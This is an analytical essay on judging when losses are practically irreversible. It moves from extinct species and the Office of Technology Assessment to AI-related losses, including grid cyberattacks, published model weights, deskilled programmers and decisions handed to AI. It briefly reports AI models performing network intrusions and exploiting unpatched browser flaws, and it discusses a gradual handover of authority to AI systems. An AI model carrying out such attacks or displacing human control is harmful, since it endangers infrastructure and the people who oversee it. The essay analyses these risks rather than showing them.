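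Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues (2017) propose something similar for species in *Inferring extinctions III*. They would set the probability needed to call a species extinct by comparing the cost of wrongly treating it as alive, which includes wasted resources, with the cost of wrongly giving up on it, known as the Romeo error. For example, a 2024 study put the chance that the slender-billed curlew was extinct at 96%, according to *Slender-billed curlew*, a page on the bird's 2025 listing as extinct. If a search were certain to find and save any survivors, the remaining 4% chance would justify it whenever saving the bird was worth more than 25 times the cost of the search.

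The same arithmetic applies to restoration. If a campaign uses resources worth 1 unit and success would be worth 20, it is worthwhile as long as it adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of recovery. So a loss with only an 8% chance of recovery can be practically irreversible and still be worth working on.

### The value of keeping the option open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher used the example of a redwood forest to show that it can be worth paying to keep an option open. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year.

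Suppose the navy hasn't closed its school yet. Keeping it open costs 3 units in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that satellite navigation will prove easy for an enemy to jam, in which case the skill will be worth 20 units in the second period. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. At the end of the first period, the navy will learn which is true.

If the navy had to decide now for both periods, it would close the school, because the expected benefit is 4 units and the cost is 6. But it can keep the school for one period and then decide. That costs 3 units for certain and gives a 20% chance of gaining 17 (the 20 units minus another period's cost), so the expected net gain is 0.4 units and the school is just worth keeping.

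The navy's third choice is to close the school now and reopen it if satellites prove unreliable. If reopening costs 10 units, this choice has an expected value of 0.2 × (17 − 10), or 1.4, which is better than keeping the school. If reopening costs more than 15, keeping the school is better. Keeping it therefore becomes more valuable, compared with closing it, as the loss becomes harder to reverse, even if the loss is never absolutely irreversible.

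Sunstein quotes three conditions that Fisher later gave for the argument to work: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more with time, and at least one choice that people can't reverse. The second is easy to forget, but if the navy would know nothing more about satellites after the first period, waiting would lose 2 units on average. MichaelA (2023) similarly argues in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay is better than acting now only if people will know more later or the action will become better. Delay also postpones benefits, and a political opportunity may pass.

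Option value can therefore be a bad argument for doing nothing, since inaction may be irreversible too. Sunstein points out that money spent on precautions often can't be recovered, and that reducing one irreversible risk can increase another, as when a country builds nuclear plants to limit climate change. The navy can't recover the 3 units, or the months its officers spent learning to use a sextant instead of something else. If a hospital delays a better way of finding cancer to preserve its doctors' old skills, some patients will die who would have lived. The judgement should depend on how large and how likely the permanent losses are on each side.

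### A procedure for reaching a verdict

Conservationists have used a standard procedure to classify species for more than thirty years, and had covered 172,620 by 2025. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors handle poor data. They use whichever criteria the data allow, give a range for uncertain values, and record a species as "data deficient" if they can't judge its risk at all. The criteria have stayed the same since 2001, but the guidance on applying them has changed 16 times.

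A judgement about a societal loss could follow a similar routine. The percentages in this example are rough guesses, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Step | The Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|
| Name the thing lost | Congress's own source of technology assessments |
| Set the standard of recovery | Functional: an office within Congress, under any name, with at least half of OTA's 150 staff |
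| Name the agent | Congress |
| Set the period | To the end of 2036 |
| Judge the cost | Tiny compared with federal spending (99%) |
| Judge the knowledge | The law and the old reports survive, and other agencies do similar work (95%) |
| Judge the actors | 34 House members asked for the money in 2025, but both parties dislike spending on Congress (15%) |
| Judge the time | Hiring would take several years, and a later Congress could cancel it (70%) |
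| Give a probability | About a 10% chance of recovery |
| Set a review date | January 2029 |

The standard of recovery has to be set early because it can decide the result. If the last Caspian tiger is dead, strict recovery is impossible, but Can and D'Cruze suggest that people might bring closely related Amur tigers to Turkey, which a looser standard could count as recovery.

A single figure like 10% looks more precise than it is. The *Red List Guidelines* suggest building a best-case and a worst-case model from the ends of each range. In the best case, cost and knowledge are certain, the other two estimates rise to 30% and 90%, and OTA's chance is 27%. In the worst case, the four estimates are 95%, 90%, 5% and 50%, and its chance is about 2%.

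None of the 14 full Congresses from 1997 to 2024 reopened the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of reopening as equally likely, gives a 25% chance that at least one of the next five Congresses will. The true chance is probably lower, because that starting assumption gives a lot of weight to high rates. If "practically irreversible" requires 90% confidence, the closure is very close to that threshold, and "possibly irreversible" seems the fairer judgement.

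The *Red List Guidelines* also require assessors to list their assumptions and give enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct the result. Can and D'Cruze propose adding independent "red teams" to challenge the assumptions, because members of an expert group tend to reinforce each other's views. This seems especially useful when the experts work far from what they are judging, as they did with the tigers.

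Some medical evidence supports using several signs and repeating the assessment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors kept treating them for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked certain eye reflexes, usually a bad sign. When the researchers used the latest test from the first two weeks, only 1 of 33 lacked them. No patient with two or more bad signs in that period did well. The study was small and left out patients whose doctors had stopped treatment early, but the researchers could compare forecasts with what happened when treatment continued.

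A forecaster should also write down in advance what would change the verdict, since it is easy to explain away an awkward event afterwards. These observations should raise the estimated chance of recovery:

- somebody restores a small part of the thing at a price the restorers could afford;
- beginners reach the old standard using only the surviving records;
- a person who controls the budget joins the restorers;
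- the replacement fails in a way that the public notices.

These should lower it:

- the outstanding cost grows faster than the budget for two reviews in a row;
- the last person able to teach the skill retires;
- people who know exactly what they lost stop asking for it.

The size of the change depends on how much more likely the observation is if recovery is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the forecaster gives OTA a 15% chance of reopening by 2036, and then committees in both chambers approve the money. If that approval is six times as likely when the office will reopen by then as when it won't, the odds of recovery rise from 15:85 to 90:85, a chance of about 51%.

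## Applying the criteria to losses caused by AI

Most losses from AI have barely begun and some may never happen, so forecasts about them rely more on comparisons with older losses, whereas a forecaster can check a guess about the Office of Technology Assessment against what fourteen Congresses did. Because nobody knows when the AI losses would occur, it is easier to ask whether a society would undo each one within twenty years of its happening than whether it would do so by a set year. A loss is practically irreversible if the chance of recovery is below 10%, possibly irreversible if it is from 10% to 50%, and recoverable if it is above 50%. The percentages for the five cases are rough guesses, meant to show which criterion decides each verdict.

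### A power grid after a cyberattack

AI has made it much easier to break into computer networks. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an intrusion into a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, and its recent examples involve spying and break-ins rather than damaged equipment. But an attacker who gets into a network can sometimes damage the machinery it controls.

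The EU's AI Act already uses the word "irreversible" for some harm caused by AI. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten if somebody dies and two for a disruption of this kind.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible:

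- somebody has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that isn't readily available;
- water, soil or air is contaminated;
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are gone and nobody can reliably reconstruct them;
- a key point in a network, such as a substation or rail junction, will take years to repair or replace;
- a satellite is lost and replacing it will take years.

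Apart from the lost records and perhaps some contamination, these can be repaired, though slowly and at great expense. Even Japan's bombed cities suffered an irreversible disruption by the first sign. That sign is a reasonable trigger for an alarm, since a regulator needs to hear about a wrecked substation before anyone knows how the repairs will go. Providers who can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. But such a report is not a forecast that the service won't come back.

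The reporting duty may not apply to an AI-assisted attack. The guidance limits the duty to harm from a high-risk system used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, which probably excludes a criminal's use of a general-purpose model. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

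Suppose an attack destroys 30 large transformers, which manufacturers build to order, and the country can get ten new ones a year. Replacing them takes three years. If the attack destroys 300, replacing them at the same rate takes 30 years, which is too long. But manufacturers would have a strong reason to increase production. If they delivered ten in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on, the country would have all 300 in the eighth year.

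Recovery also looks likely on the other criteria. Engineers would still know how a grid works, and everyone, including the people who control the money, would notice a blackout and want it to end. The chance of restoring the service within twenty years is perhaps 95%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns an attack on many countries at once, because they would all need the same equipment from the same few factories.

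The deaths caused by the blackout would be irreversible, and the loss of some records might be too. If attackers erased a land registry and all its backups, officials could rebuild much of it from mortgages, tax bills and owners' copies, but they would still have to guess about some plots.

### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Some developers publish their weights for anybody to download. A developer who regrets this can take down its own copy but can't delete other people's or find out how many there are. Weights are harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant because they are just a file, and anyone with a hidden copy can publish it again. No budget would solve this, so the chance of recalling a popular model is well below 1%.

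A society can limit the harm from the release of an open-weight model without undoing the release. This is easier when open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, because defenders have more time to prepare.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because nobody published a stronger open model.

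The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared closed models with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. As Raschka notes, companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. A company that used these to fix software could therefore start earlier than these figures suggest.

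Defenders therefore have roughly three to seven months to find flaws with a closed model before anyone can download an equally good one. That is plenty of time for a program that updates itself every few weeks, but not for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years. Even quick updates leave users exposed for a while. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Developers can reduce this risk by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

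So far AI's damage to cybersecurity looks serious but manageable, though a few months is too short a time to settle the question. In April 2026 Anthropic presented its model Claude Mythos as a serious security risk. That autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the model's weights had leaked, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Then came "Black October", a wave of critical software vulnerabilities and reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word because catching up will be expensive. The chaos has mostly been confined to companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure has kept working.

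Other harms are harder to repair than a software flaw. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The authorities can punish people who sell or use such systems, but they can't remove the models from every computer that has them. Somebody whose fake picture has spread online may never be able to remove every copy.

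So the release is practically irreversible, while the extra damage from cyberattacks probably isn't. There may be a 70% chance that within twenty years such attacks do no more harm than they would have done without the release, though anything from 40% to 90% seems defensible. A developer who is unsure about a model should usually wait, since it can publish the weights next month but can't take them back once they're out. How much the delay achieves depends on what other developers release. If a rival will publish an equally good model in three months, withholding this one gains about three months.

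### A profession that can't work without AI

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026. This figure doesn't show whether the company's engineers could still write the code themselves. Many of them probably learned to program before AI could do much of it, so they are unlikely to have lost the skill yet. The studies of doctors who use AI are too short to show how quickly that might happen.

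Suppose that by 2040 no working programmer can build or repair a large program without AI. Strict recovery would require training people who can. Functional recovery would require only that programmers can keep working when a particular AI system fails or its supplier cuts them off.

Published weights make functional recovery much easier. A supplier can go bankrupt, triple its prices or withdraw from a country, but it can't take back a model that programmers have already downloaded, which is also why a dangerous release is so hard to undo. If open models still trailed closed ones by as much as they did in December 2026, programmers who lost every closed model would fall back about three months instead of having to work unaided. They would need enough computers to run the open model, and it wouldn't help if all models shared a flaw that nobody could spot. Still, the chance of functional recovery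 seems high, perhaps 85%.

For strict recovery, the estimates might be:

- an 80% chance that somebody could afford it, since a few thousand trainees would cost a government little, even if they produced nothing useful for years;
- a 90% chance that enough knowledge survives, because textbooks and old code are everywhere and a learner can run a program to see whether it works;
- a 25% chance that anyone with enough power wants the skill back;
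- a 60% chance that they keep paying until it returns.

Multiplying the estimates gives about an 11% chance of recovery, so the loss is possibly irreversible and very close to practically irreversible. The main obstacle is a lack of motivated actors. Employers would see cheaper software, and programmers who had never worked unaided would have little reason to miss it. A disastrous failure that AI systems couldn't repair might change this. If it raised the third estimate to 75%, the chance of recovery would be about 32%.

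If people still need to check the code that AI writes, keeping a few thousand programmers in practice would be far cheaper than restoring the skill later.

### Text and images of unknown origin

Until late 2022, readers could assume that a person had written almost any essay or news article. They no longer can, and most of what people and machines have produced since then carries no reliable record of who or what made it.

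Detection software is of limited help. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a school ran it on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, it would flag 52 of those and 72 of the 800 written by pupils, so most of the accused would be innocent. Later detectors have done much better on unedited text. But people also edit AI drafts and have AI edit their own, and even a perfect detector couldn't sort such mixed text into human and machine work.

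Estimating how much of a collection involved AI is easier than identifying which items did. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimates that AI helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on counts of words such as "delves" that suddenly became common. The estimate depended on having earlier abstracts for comparison.

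Records of origin work better for new material than for old. A camera can attach a signed record to a photograph, and some AI companies put hidden watermarks in their models' output. A valid record or watermark is good evidence of a file's origin, but a missing one proves little, because a screenshot can remove the signed record and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

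Archives from before generative AI are the best remaining source of text known to be written by people. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors once had a similar problem with steel. Nuclear tests put radioactive dust into the air from 1945, and some of it got into new steel, so they salvaged metal from old ships. After governments stopped testing in the open air, the contamination faded and new steel became clean enough for most uses. Machine-written text won't fade in this way, and the old archives can't be used to study how people write in 2035.

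Protecting existing archives takes few resources. A library can calculate a digital fingerprint of its collection, a short code that changes if anyone alters the collection, and publish it. If someone later adds a forged article dated 1998, the collection's fingerprint will no longer match the published one. The library has to do this while it can still trust its copies.

People have lost the ability to tell which of everything made since 2022 is human work and which is AI work. This loss is practically irreversible, with a chance of recovery below 1%, because nobody recorded the origin of most of that work and nobody can reconstruct it now. The narrower ability to establish the origin of new work where it matters most, such as in exams, court evidence and news photographs, looks recoverable, with a chance of perhaps 60%. Exam boards can supervise candidates while they write, and courts can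 ask for signed originals. Many organizations also have a reason to restore this ability, including AI companies, which want human writing to train their models on.

### Decisions handed to AI systems

People can delegate decisions and still be in charge, so recovery here means that they can change the rules or take the decisions back, and then do the job adequately.

Recovery is likely when the loss is limited to a single agency. Suppose an AI system decides all of a country's benefit claims and does it badly. The chances might be 95% that the government can afford to replace it, 90% that enough people know how, 85% that ministers want to, and 90% that they finish. Multiplying these gives about a 65% chance of recovery, so the loss is recoverable.

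The outlook is much worse if AI systems make most important decisions across government and business. Replacing them everywhere would cost far more, and each organisation would find it hard to go back while its competitors and suppliers kept using AI. Fewer people would understand what they were taking over. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the danger of AI becoming so ingrained in society that people can't really understand what it is doing but have to rely on it (The Washington Times, 2025). If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people would also lose the leverage they need to demand the decisions back.

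Multiplying estimates of 60%, 70%, 50% and 60% gives a chance of recovery of about 13%. This is the least certain of these figures because nobody has seen a society like that. Slightly more pessimistic or optimistic assumptions would give a chance between 2% and 40%.

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether such a handover would be a loss. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths.

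That is a good argument about driving, where nearly everyone agrees on the goal and can count the crashes. It doesn't extend easily to government. People disagree about what a national budget is for, so a country can't use a measure like the accident rate to settle how to divide it between pensioners and schools.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea that he favoured surrendering free will "absurd". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its original report. Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also opposed one.

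The dispute is a mildly encouraging sign that motivated actors exist. The heads of rival companies are competing to be seen as defenders of human control, which they would be unlikely to do if nobody cared about it. Politicians are also raising the issue. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, not robots.

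But companies can use phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build, as Amodei accused unnamed rivals of doing. Anthropic's statements should be tested against its practice too. Amodei says that AI shouldn't build its successors without meaningful human supervision, but Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next model. The distinction between delegating tasks and handing over government may also be hard to maintain. An agency could delegate a thousand tasks, each for a sensible reason, and leave its director with nothing to decide except whether to renew the contract.

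### Two school districts that changed course

Schools provide better evidence that reversal is still politically possible, because some districts have already reversed course. On 2 September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the United States, banned AI tools for pupils through eighth grade (about age 14). The ban lasts a year and covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's pupils, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. It exempts some uses, including technology for disabled pupils and those learning English. The same day Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

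Organised restorers seem to have been decisive in winning New York's moratorium. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that the city proposed much looser rules in March, which would have left most decisions to individual teachers. Parents and teachers had formed a coalition the previous autumn to demand a moratorium. After an intense backlash, the head of the city's schools admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer. Los Angeles had its own reasons for caution, since Ed, the custom AI platform it launched in 2024, had failed, as Blume (2026) notes in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

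Blocking AI in schools was harder technically than politically. Los Angeles used software to block generative AI on student laptops and tablets, but Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning AI off for a whole district is very difficult, and perhaps impossible. In New York, a few days before term began, nobody had said which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Suppliers can make blocking easier. Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI, according to Jiang (2026) in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*.

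New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in schools within weeks of its release in late 2022. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and that August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. The cities could also relax their new limits when they expire in 2027, though Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition this time.

Schools are also an easy case. ChatGPT had been out for less than four years, so nearly every experienced teacher had taught without it and many parents remembered school without it. Banning AI on school devices also doesn't stop pupils from using it at home. The two districts show that a large public body can still refuse AI, which was uncertain in 2025, but they had hardly begun to lose the ability to teach without it.

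### Will AI losses mostly be correctable?

The best-known case for optimism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to leave people in control. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A new AI capability affects society only after companies build it into products and people change how they work.
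2. These later steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly.
3. So most harms will appear gradually, and people will have time to notice and correct them.
4. Governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from harm, and be wary of drastic attempts to stop AI from spreading.

Some evidence supports the second step. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observes that daily life mostly carried on as before when AI passed the popular idea of the Turing test by conversing like a person. But adoption isn't slow everywhere. Software companies, which are the companies that build AI, changed how they work within a couple of years.

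The third step is the weakest because a gradual loss gives people time to act, but also time to forget, as with the declining fish stocks, and to reorganise their lives around the replacement, as with the county's railway. People can correct a slow change only if their ability to do so declines more slowly than the loss grows.

Whether governments can afford to wait for problems to appear also depends on whether they can reverse the decision later. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works for OpenAI, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic government is sort of meant to be reactive, responding to people's impulses. That works well for benefit claims and school laptops, where a government can change its policy the next year, but badly for publishing an AI model's weights, because a government that reacts afterwards can deal only with the consequences.

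Those who expect lock-in also tend to leave a gap in their argument. They describe how each step makes the next reversal harder, then assume that nobody interrupts the process, but parents in New York did. Companies could also keep people in charge because customers, insurers or courts insist on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, jointly published a list of views they share. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, and that systems this capable, if they came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that AI shouldn't make important decisions by itself or control critical systems. They still disagree, mainly about how soon the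 most dangerous kind of handover will be possible and whether institutions will resist it.

Researchers could test part of this by recording how often organisations scale back their use of AI and how much it costs them. If organisations that have used AI for eight years scale back as often and as cheaply as those that have used it for two, losses are probably staying correctable. If reversals become rarer and more expensive with time, even among organisations that regret using AI, lock-in is under way. The test would need several years of data, so collection should start now.

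| Loss | Standard of recovery | Weakest criterion | Chance within 20 years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid after an attack | Service as reliable as before | Time | 95% | Recoverable |
| Published weights: the release | No copies left outside the developer | Cost | Below 1% | Practically irreversible |
| Published weights: cyber harm | No more damage than without the release | Time | 70% (40–90%) | Probably recoverable |
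| Profession dependent on AI | People can do the work unaided | Actors | 11% | Possibly irreversible |
| Profession dependent on AI | Work continues if a supplier fails | Cost | 85% | Recoverable |
| Text and images since 2022 | Everything sorted by origin | Knowledge | Below 1% | Practically irreversible |
| New text and images | Origin known where it matters most | Cost | 60% | Recoverable, low confidence |
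| Decisions in one agency | People can take them back and do the job | Actors | 65% | Recoverable |
| Decisions across government and business | People can take them back and do the job | Actors | 13% (2–40%) | Possibly irreversible, very uncertain |
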